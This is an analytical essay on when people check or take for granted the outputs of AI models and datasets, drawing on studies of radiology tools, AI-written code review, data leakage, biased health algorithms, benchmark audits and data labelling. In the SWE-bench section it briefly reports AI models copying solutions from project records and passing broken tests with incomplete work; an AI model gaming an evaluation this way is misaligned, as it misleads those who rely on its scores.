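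In one lung case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not. He zoomed in on each and scrolled through the neighbouring images, then accepted two and rejected one. Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. They had seen their tool mark harmless tissue for years, and one called looking at its results "just another step for me to do". In the bone age department, a radiologist estimated a child's bone age at 8 or 9, and the tool estimated nearly 10. She tried to work out why, but she had only one X-ray and a textbook to look at, and she found nothing new in them.

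So the opacity of a tool did not lead these doctors to accept its output without question. The lung radiologists investigated the output even though they couldn't see how the tool worked. The breast radiologists had mostly stopped investigating because they had concluded that it wasn't worth their time.

Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists who did not engage with a tool either accepted its results blindly or ignored them, but in nearly all the cases they describe, the radiologists ignored the results. If anyone at the hospital took an output for granted, it was probably when the tool agreed with them. When it did, the lung radiologists felt relieved and moved on quickly. Agreement is some evidence that a reading is right, but a doctor and a program could both miss a nodule that sits behind two ribs, as some do.

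Lung radiologists had also come to depend on having the tool available. One of them relied on it for every scan, though she still checked its results. When the results failed to load one afternoon, she messaged a technician, then phoned, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly wrote her report without them.

The doctors probably kept checking the tool's answers because regulatory guidelines made them commit to their own judgment first, and because they knew they would be held responsible for mistakes. "At the end of the day, you're still responsible," one said. Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that hospitals with fewer resources and lower standards would be less careful, but they did not study any. They also couldn't tell which department was right, because they had no record of what later happened to the patients, so the study can't measure automation bias.

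### Before the habit forms

Sepsis Watch is a program that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme and often fatal reaction to infection. The researchers who built it expected its users to be suspicious. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke University Hospital before the program was fully introduced. It therefore shows what people asked for before they would rely on a model, but can't show how they behaved once they did.

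The team distinguished between proving that a model works and proving how it works. Because nobody could explain how this model reached its scores, they thought they had to be more rigorous in proving that it worked. They found that statistics persuaded administrators, while doctors and nurses on the wards responded more to individual cases in which they could imagine having made the same oversight.

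The team also worried that staff would ignore the program. People can get used to dismissing alarms automatically, just as they can get used to obeying them. Nurses had dismissed 63.4 per cent of the alerts from Duke's existing, simpler warning system for patients at risk of cardiac arrest or death.

Smaller organisations may want to test a model but lack the money. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at startups, public bodies and companies outside the technology giants. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce models with different faults, so large companies often train several and keep the best. In the study, only the organisation with the most advanced technology did this. A startup that analysed videos of dogs could not afford the extra training.

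The head of analytics at a property company told Hopkins and Booth that Amazon's tools were good but involved "a lot of black box work". The company wanted the convenience but also to be able to audit and debug its own software. That sounds more like suspending disbelief than taking a tool for granted. Hopkins and Booth also noticed developers leaving responsibility to the users and specialists who would work with the model after them. If those users assume the developers have already tested the model, they are in the same position as the bankers who split the work.

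### What people say about checking chatbots

The bankers, the hospital staff and the smaller organisations used earlier systems, mostly built for one kind of task. Someone may ask a language model about both tax law and spreadsheets, and may get equally fluent answers whether or not they are right. Many good answers about spreadsheets are therefore a poor reason to stop checking the model's answers about tax law.

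Two newer studies suggest that people know they need to check a model's output. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes 15 researchers who thought aloud as they worked. Eleven never came to trust the tools consistently and had to keep verifying what they produced. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior software developers decided whether to use AI or work by hand based on whether they could check the result. They said they were more careful because a mistake would have worse consequences for them, although earlier writers had expected beginners to accept wrong answers more readily.

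*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reports that people rarely treated AI output as ready to use when correctness or their reputation was at stake. They went back to search engines or primary sources such as legislation, and some firms assigned a particular person to check the output.

This evidence is a real objection to the story of the moderator, but it is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from people describing their own habits or working in front of a researcher, and few people will tell an interviewer that they send things out unread. But the studies agree that people check when they will have to answer for the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified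 more and showed less automation bias. The moderator's colleague, who only reads a weekly total, is not accountable for any particular tweet.

### Twice as much code and no more reversals

Software companies keep records of who checked what, so researchers there don't have to depend on what people say they checked. A programmer submits a change to a program as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the program.

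In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

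The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The records show what gave way.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

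This study comes closer than the others to showing that checks thin out over time. But approval without comment doesn't always mean a change went unchecked, because a reviewer may read it closely and find nothing wrong. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance. Reviewers seem to have remained suspicious of AI-written changes but run short of time to check them.

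The company's quality figures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) a change already in the program stayed flat or fell slightly. One might conclude from this that the missing reviews had not been needed.

But the reversal rate includes only faults that someone noticed, traced to a particular change, and fixed by undoing that change instead of writing a repair. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and that people notice and undo half of them. The reversal rate is 2 per cent. If 80 of every 1,000 are faulty but people read less of the code and catch only a quarter of the faults, the rate is still 2 per cent, although the number of faults left in the program has tripled from 20 to 60.

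These figures are invented, and some faults would not stay hidden like this. If a change stops customers from logging in, they will complain whether or not anyone reviewed it. The flat rate is therefore decent evidence that AI-written code did not start causing obvious failures. It is much weaker evidence about undiscovered security holes, or about code that works today but that no one will be able to modify in two years. He et al. similarly see no sudden drop in quality, but say that reversals do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain.

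The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to fix AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was added, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the codebase. But the researchers did not know which files each fix changed, so they could not tell whether it repaired the AI-written change or older code.

Public projects show a milder form of the same pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations that publish AI software. For ordinary contributors who showed no sign of using AI, the share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as contributors submitted far more code. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share reviewed by a person fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. In projects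 that were active throughout, the fall was smaller, to about 40 per cent.

Some people who build the most advanced models say they have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher said that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first had produced. One AI system can catch another's mistakes, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same ones, much as a classifier and its test labels can share the same errors.

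Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible for perhaps ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on it. The audit tests whether people understand the work, so a team could fail even if its code has no faults.

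### Proofs that a computer has checked

People can know that a theorem is true, and use it, without reading its proof if Lean, a program that checks proofs, has accepted it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

Someone who doubts a proof that Lean has accepted can run it through a separately written checker, in case Lean's kernel has a bug. She can also have Lean list the assumptions the proof uses, in case the author slipped in an extra one. But a person has to read the formal statement to tell whether it means what everybody thinks it means.

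A conjecture by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus shows how a statement can go wrong. It says that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x, 1/y and 1/z. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In Lean, division between whole numbers rounds down unless the author specifies otherwise, so all four of these fractions become 0 and the case n = 5 is solved by 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. Every larger n works the same way, and n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would be a proof of a trivial statement instead of the conjecture.

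This means people still need to read the statements, though it doesn't cast doubt on the proofs. A statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to check than they used to.

A checked proof may still not explain why a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, using a computer to go through well over a thousand cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole argument with the proof checker Coq. Nobody has good reason to doubt the theorem now, but a long list of cases gives readers little idea of why four colours are enough. This needn't matter to an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem holds, but it probably matters to a student who hopes to learn from the proof.

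Mathematicians could reasonably take a checked proof for granted, but some choose to work through it anyway to learn why the theorem is true, which may help them with the next problem.

### When relying on a model is reasonable

People need not check everything. If the moderator reads every flagged tweet, the model saves her no time, and a mathematician who re-proved every theorem she cited would have no time to prove new ones.

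Having another check that still works when the moderator isn't looking matters more. She could have a colleague label a hundred random tweets a month, flagged and unflagged, without seeing the model's answers. At half a minute each, that would take 50 minutes. The check would not explain how the model works, but it would catch a new slur within a few weeks if the slur was common enough to appear in the sample.

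Such a check has to be independent of the source of the model's error. Elish retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This was correct in the hospital's records, because doctors had been sending the asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. The model had no data on this. More records from the same hospital would have confirmed the prediction, and a doctor who acted on it by sending such patients home could have killed them. One of the Sepsis Watch team's leaders said they knew only that their model could predict a first episode of sepsis in patients at Duke University Hospital who had not yet gone to intensive care. The leader added that another hospital would have to test it again.

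Doboszewski and Elder describe a case from astronomy where the outside checks are good, a search for asteroids in old pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. An asteroid that crosses the view during an exposure leaves a streak. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 of these streaks. Researchers used the volunteers' answers to train a model, which then searched the whole archive and produced 2,487 new candidates. The scientists went through them and confirmed 1,701.

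Nobody knew how the model recognised asteroid streaks, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that this knowledge wasn't needed. Astronomers already knew what the streaks look like, people could in principle have searched the archive by eye, and experts examined what the model found. The experts rejected nearly a third of the candidates, so they did not take the model's output for granted. Later users can take the streaks on the list for granted with some confidence, but checking the candidates could not reveal any streaks the model had missed.

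Images of black holes are harder to check, because no one can go and look. They are also slow to produce. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, published an image in 2024 from observations made in 2018. Future telescopes will collect far more data, and machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder would trust machine learning where other methods can independently check the image, and in those cases they see little need to make the model explainable.

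They are more worried about the simulations that astronomers use to interpret their observations. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation matches all the observations. The physics may be incomplete, or one of the measurements may be wrong, and the simulations are too complicated for anyone to tell which. A machine learning method trained on such simulations would inherit the problem, and comparing its images with the same simulations would not reveal it.

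## What makes people reopen a settled result, and how they settle it again

A faulty model, unlike Latour's broken projector, usually keeps producing answers that look like its good ones, so people need another reason to doubt it. A result may seem too good or too strange, or may conflict with what somebody knows from their own job. An outsider may audit the model. Somebody may also put a model or dataset to a new use, which is often how a breakdown first shows up. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention models that learned to predict pneumonia from one hospital's images but failed on another's because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

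### Five explanations for a score of 99 per cent

Suppose the team's hateful-tweet classifier scores 99 per cent on their held-out test set, where earlier models scored about 75. They can't tell from the score why it is so high.

| Where the cause may lie | How it could produce 99 per cent | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Hateful tweets are easier to recognise than anyone thought | Test the model on tweets from another source |
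| The model | It has learned something that earlier models missed | See whether a much simpler model does as well |
| The code | A bug lets the program see the test labels | Give every tweet a random label; the score should fall to chance |
| The data split | Copies of the same tweet are in both the training and test sets | Remove the copies and test again |
| The labels | All the "hateful" tweets came from one website and the rest from another | Find out how each tweet got its label |

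The team will probably start with the quickest checks. They can search for copies in an afternoon, while collecting and labelling new tweets may take weeks.

Several of these faults are forms of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually inflates the model's score, because the model can't use that relationship on the cases it is meant for.

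What the team should suspect first depends on what they believed before they saw the score. In an invented example, they initially put the chance of leakage at 20 per cent, the chance that the model can really recognise hateful tweets almost perfectly at 2 per cent, and the chance that it is an ordinary model at 78 per cent. Leakage and real ability would each produce such a score half the time, and an ordinary model would do so once in a thousand times. To update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the team multiplies each one by the chance of getting the score under that explanation, then divides by the sum of the three products, which is 0.11078.

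| Explanation | Before the score | Chance of such a score | Product | After the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 90% |
| Real ability | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 9% |
| Ordinary model | 0.78 | 0.001 | 0.00078 | 1% |

Now suppose a more optimistic team start with the first two probabilities swapped, so that real ability has 20 per cent and leakage 2 per cent. With everything else the same, they end up about 90 per cent sure of real ability. Both teams have reasoned correctly from the same score, which all but rules out an ordinary model. But neither team can use the score to choose between leakage and real ability, because it is equally likely under either.

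### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins based his idea of the experimenters' regress on an argument among physicists in the 1970s over whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. A good detector was one that gave the right result, but the physicists had built the detectors to learn what the right result was. When another detector found no waves, physicists could blame either that detector or Weber's, depending on whether they believed him.

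The two teams are in a similar position. They can't judge the test without knowing how good the model is, or judge the model without knowing whether the test is sound.

Collins thought experiments alone could not end such an argument. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that evidence had ended it in Weber's case, because Weber's critics calibrated their detectors and found mistakes in his analysis.

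The invented example gives some support to both. The teams need a result that is more likely under one explanation than the other, so they try the model on tweets from a new source. Suppose a model with real ability would do well there 80 per cent of the time, and one that had benefited from leakage only 5 per cent. If the model does well, the sceptical team's probability for real ability rises from 9 to about 62 per cent, and the optimists' rises above 99. If it does badly, the sceptics' probability falls to about 2 per cent, but the optimists' is still about 66 per cent, and they may reasonably start asking what is wrong with the new tweets. One good test brings the teams closer, but they may need several before they agree.

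### How often people find leakage

The sceptics' starting figure of 20 per cent is invented, but there is some evidence on how common leakage is. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that had reported leakage in other researchers' work, affecting 294 studies in 17 fields. The latest count, published in May 2024 in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 41 such papers and 648 affected studies in 30 fields. Nearly a quarter of those studies are in law, because one review found leakage in 156 of the 171 legal studies it examined.

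Some of the mistakes are simple. One team trained a model to predict high blood pressure and included as an input whether the patient took drugs for the condition. Another put images from the same patients in both the training and test sets, then made claims about new patients. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for scientists who use machine learning, cites a review of 24 papers on predicting premature birth, 21 of which had leakage. In 11 of them, the researchers had added examples of the rarer outcome before splitting the data, so near-copies of the same case could end up in both the training and test sets.

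These counts don't give a rate for science as a whole, because reviewers tend to look where they already suspect trouble. They could also be far too low, because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a likely "vast underestimate" and suggests that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking each other's work. A field can therefore appear free of errors because nobody has checked it. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leakage.

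Kapoor and Narayanan also reopened a result. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers and found leakage in all four that claimed the complex models did better. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors from the papers alone, without rerunning the analysis.

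### Smiles and mugshots

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend a study in which they trained four classifiers on photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them criminals. The best classifier classified about 90% of the men correctly. Wu and Zhang write that they had expected machine learning to refute the old belief that a face reveals character, but they accepted the opposite conclusion after seeing the results.

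In Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who taught a course on misleading uses of data, gave another explanation, that the algorithms were detecting smiles. According to the study, the criminals had more curved upper lips, a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and eyes set closer together. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. The criminals' photographs came from the police, while the other men's came from the web, where people generally want to look pleasant. Bergstrom and West did this without examining the algorithms.

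Smiling is a good explanation, but the critics could not prove it. They had seen only six of the original photographs and some composite faces, and smiling doesn't explain the distance between the eyes. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only faces that looked more relaxed.

The objection about where the photographs came from is harder to answer, because any consistent difference between the two sources would have helped the classifiers, whether or not it involved smiling. Wu and Zhang say they took precautions against differences between cameras. They also gave the faces random labels and found that the classifiers then did no better than chance. That is evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. But random labels are also unrelated to a photograph's source,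 so the classifiers would have failed this test whether they had originally learned to recognise criminals or police photographs.

Bergstrom and West also objected to the labels. A conviction records what a court decided, so a classifier might learn the facial features of people whom courts tend to convict. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight".

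In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) tested the objection about sources on a later study by Hashemi and Hall, which had reported 97 per cent accuracy. Hashemi and Hall took all their photos of criminals from one archive of American police mugshots and their photos of everyone else from five other collections. They had noticed this and wrote that it might have helped the classifier "slightly".

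Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,721 photographs from the mugshot archive and 1,721 from one ordinary collection. It classified 95.86 per cent of held-out photographs correctly. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it classified 63 per cent of them as criminals. So a classifier can score about as well as Hashemi and Hall's without being able to recognise criminals. This leaves little reason to believe Hashemi and Hall's interpretation, though it does not establish what their model had learned. While Bowyer and colleagues' paper was under review, Hashemi or Hall told them that the pair had agreed to retract their own paper.

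The criticism of Wu and Zhang has itself become a settled result. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the criminals' pictures were prison mugshots and that the team had effectively built a smile classifier. But Wu and Zhang had said the pictures were ordinary government ID photographs, and Bergstrom and West had admitted that it was hard to be certain about the smiles. These qualifications disappeared in the retelling, much as qualifications had disappeared from statements about TRF.

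### A health program that passed its own test

The face classifiers attracted critics because their results were so strange, whereas the American health program that measured illness by the cost of care looked sound. Hospitals relied on it to choose patients for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

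The program was built to predict cost, and by that measure it was fair. Among patients with the same middling score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The program did not use race as an input. Anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had the patients' medical records. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the extra help, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose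 from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels.

| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients in its highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% |

The third model, which predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, fell between these two. Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who compared only their accuracy might have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

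Doctors had the final say on many patients and could see each patient's records, but apparently they made little use of the records to question the scores and correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2 per cent were Black. A simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores gave 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Doubts inside a company

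Most doubts about data are never published in a journal. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) describe how such doubts arose and went away at a large American internet company they call DeepNetwork. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the two collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

The data science team wanted to predict which customers would cancel a service. Only about 20 per cent of the customers flagged by one model, and 30 per cent of those flagged by the other, cancelled. The director of data science was disappointed, and a business analyst who had hoped for 80 or 90 per cent said his expectations were "shattered". The team came to accept the scores, although they did not improve. They argued that people cancel for reasons that no dataset records, and that 30 per cent was better than nothing. They also stopped labelling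 customers as likely or unlikely to leave and instead gave the business a list ranked by risk, which drew less attention to the wrong predictions.

When the team presented the results, the analysts were won over within minutes by a list of the factors that most influenced the models' predictions, which matched what they already believed about their customers. Then one analyst asked why a factor that the company considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager answered that the company might already be handling that factor so well that it no longer predicted cancellations.

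That could be true, but if a familiar factor confirms the model when it ranks at the top and shows how well the business is run when it ranks lower, then no ranking could count against the model. The analysts did at least agree to a pilot test, which could count against it. On another project, staff rejected a model because its results completely matched their existing views, so they learned nothing from it.

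The same team also worked for a business that sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who need loans. Max, a data scientist who had built one of the two cancellation models, was puzzled to find more than 50,000 applicants who earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed the figures were errors and wanted to fix them, but the director told him, "Don't fix anything, please!" People with good salaries can still have poor credit because of large debts or a past bankruptcy. The director's knowledge of the business settled the doubt and kept the team from deleting good data.

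The credit scores were a more serious problem. The company had them for only about 100,000 of a million applicants, and only as ranges, which differed between suppliers. The analysts simplified the task to whether a score was above or below 500. But many applicants were in the range from 476 to 525, so nobody could tell which side of 500 their scores were on. After several other attempts, Max deleted everyone in that range, and his model reached 76 per cent.

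Passi and Jackson present this as a practical workaround, and Max admitted it was imperfect. It also resembles a form of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan list. Their example is a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made the model look better than it was. Max's 76 per cent was calculated without the applicants who were hardest to classify, although the business would still have to deal with them.

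The business team were still not satisfied. They disliked the score, and Max could not explain why his model made particular decisions. The director proposed that they trust the model provisionally and verify it in a pilot test. The business team refused even that, and Max went back to work on the model.

### A benchmark and its replacement

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix faults in real software, using problems that programmers had already solved in public projects. A model is given a description of the problem and the old code, and it succeeds if its solution passes the original programmers' tests. Some of the problems in the first version, from 2023, were unfair or impossible. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and in August 2024 it released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon routinely reported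 scores on this corrected dataset.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company reopened the question. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. A newer model, GPT-5.2, had also solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible to solve.

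At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an older model had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. One problem's tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a good solution that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that every model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which meant that this material had been in the models' training data. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

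In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

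If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70 per cent, so a score of 80.3 must include some passes on broken tasks. Such passes are possible because some tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records.

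OpenAI attributes many of the faults to using tests for a purpose they weren't written for. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. Tests that work well for that change can still be a poor way to judge every other possible solution.

The company sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it is not a neutral auditor, though this finding embarrassed it too. Others had also reported problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online discussion, one person reports auditing the entire benchmark alone and judging 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. This person told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

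### Rules for the next case

After a failure, researchers often try to agree on a rule to prevent another. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper that uses machine learning to label images if the examples of each label come from entirely different sources. Their rule would have stopped both studies of criminals' faces. They also intend it to cover the opposite mistake, which researchers had made with a dataset for recognising relatives. Its makers had cropped each parent-and-child pair from a single photograph, and a program that only compared the colours of the two pictures beat several published methods. The critics who discovered this advised everyone to stop using the dataset.

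Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to fill in a 21-question "model info sheet" and argue in it that their results are free of each type of leakage. They say the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), written by a group of 19 researchers, sets out broader reporting standards.

People can still give wrong answers on an info sheet, and others can verify those answers only if they can rerun the analysis. The *REFORMS* appendix cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, but for 1,669 of those papers they didn't share it.

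### What the auditors took for granted

Passi and Jackson observe that people who doubt one part of a project have to trust several others at the same time. They quote the historian Steven Shapin, who wrote that distrust takes place "on the *margins* of trusting systems". Donohue could question the textbook forms of the DNA bases because he took much other chemistry for granted.

Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses to question cost as a measure of illness. But patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor, and the researchers attribute Black patients' lower costs to their getting less care. Black patients' records may therefore leave out some of their illnesses, in which case the true gap is wider than the study found. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern, so the main finding does not depend on the diagnoses alone.

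OpenAI's auditors likewise had to label the tasks themselves, as "broken" or "not broken", and the engineers considered more tasks broken than the agents did. When the agents had named a particular kind of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74 per cent of cases. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed as closely, so any faults it missed are still there.

Someone could audit these auditors in turn, and the process would have no natural end. In practice, people can stop when the remaining doubts wouldn't change what they do. The agents and the engineers disagreed about dozens of tasks, but a benchmark with 200 broken tasks out of 731 is no more useful for comparing the best models than one with 249.

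## Who may doubt the data and who has to accept it

OpenAI's engineers could call 249 benchmark tasks broken because the company had asked them to look for faults and was ready to act on what they found. Most people who handle data have much less freedom. Some lack access, as CK did with her credit score. Others lack standing: they can see the data and raise a doubt, but nobody has to answer it. Others follow a convention, such as reporting results on the dataset that everyone else in the field uses. Publishing a dataset helps people who lack access but does little for those who lack standing.

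### Labellers who have to ask the client

Labellers see the data more closely than anyone. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia relied on about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per image. The researchers interviewed 24 people, including managers at three larger labelling companies and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labelled images.

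One client in Sofia wanted labelled photographs for a facial recognition model. The labellers had to record each person's sex, age group and ethnicity, choosing the ethnicity from seven options: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Most of the labellers themselves had no obvious place on the list. Ali, who managed the project, said that nobody had asked him any questions about it. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a picture whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said, "Everything is clear!"

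Ali seems to have taken the categories for granted. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, had been sure of her own interpretation on an earlier project until the client said it was all wrong. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along". Questions at her company went from labeller to reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality analyst and finally the client, who made the final decision. At both companies, labellers usually settled a doubt by asking someone above them instead of comparing answers with each other. The founder of the Sofia company said of her clients, "We usually obey everything that they say."

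This deference is often reasonable. Another group in Sofia outlined damage on photographs of cars, and only the founder had even a vague idea that the labels might help insurers process claims. Only the client could know how deep a scratch had to be for its product to count it. But with the faces, the client presumably knew no more than the labellers did about a stranger's ethnicity.

Labellers could still feel constrained when a client left the categories to them. A team in Buenos Aires had to devise its own categories for the vehicles entering a petrol station. They argued about whether an SUV was a car, worried about what the client expected, and tried to guess what it would value most. Their quality analyst wanted to cross-check the counts but said the client would not pay for it.

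The study covers only two companies in detail. In Sofia, the founder helped select the interviewees, and many of them spoke limited English and gave simple answers. Some may have had doubts they could not express, or did not want to express about a paying client.

*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), based on observing and interviewing freelance and outsourced workers, puts more weight on the workers' own influence. They brought their perspectives on identity to collecting and labelling images, which led to unintended biases when the client's instructions did not address identity. The two findings are compatible, because a labeller's background can affect which ethnicity she picks for a face even though she has no say in the options.

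Developers can also choose labellers who are unlikely to disagree with them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop language models, describes how OpenAI's researchers selected about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. They chose them partly by how closely the contractors agreed with them about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it excludes some of the people most likely to object to the researchers' judgements. The survey found no further information about the labellers for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

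### Authors who know the compromises and builders who fix their own copy

The people who organise the labelling can question almost anything. In *Pixels and Weights* (2025), a doctoral thesis based on fieldwork in computer vision laboratories, Engdahl followed researchers as they built a benchmark. The benchmark's published standards depended on less visible work to keep everyone cooperating. The organisers therefore know about compromises that later users never hear of, and they can rewrite an instruction or collect the labels again if they have the money and time.

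They are also usually the only people who can find out why a label is wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeller's identity. Suppose a tweet has the wrong label. The labeller may have pressed the wrong key, or the guidelines may have been unclear. The tweet may be impossible to judge without the conversation around it, or reasonable people may disagree about it, or the labeller may not belong to the group that would recognise the insult. Each problem needs a different remedy, but someone who downloads the file sees the same label in every case.

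A model builder can still spot the 0 and change it. Harvey and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that practitioners regularly notice label errors in public datasets but generally don't document or publish them. If fifty teams each spend two days finding the same bad labels, they spend a hundred days on work that one published list would have reduced to two. The lack of documentation also misleads newcomers, because a dataset that many people have privately corrected looks the same as one that nobody has had reason to correct.

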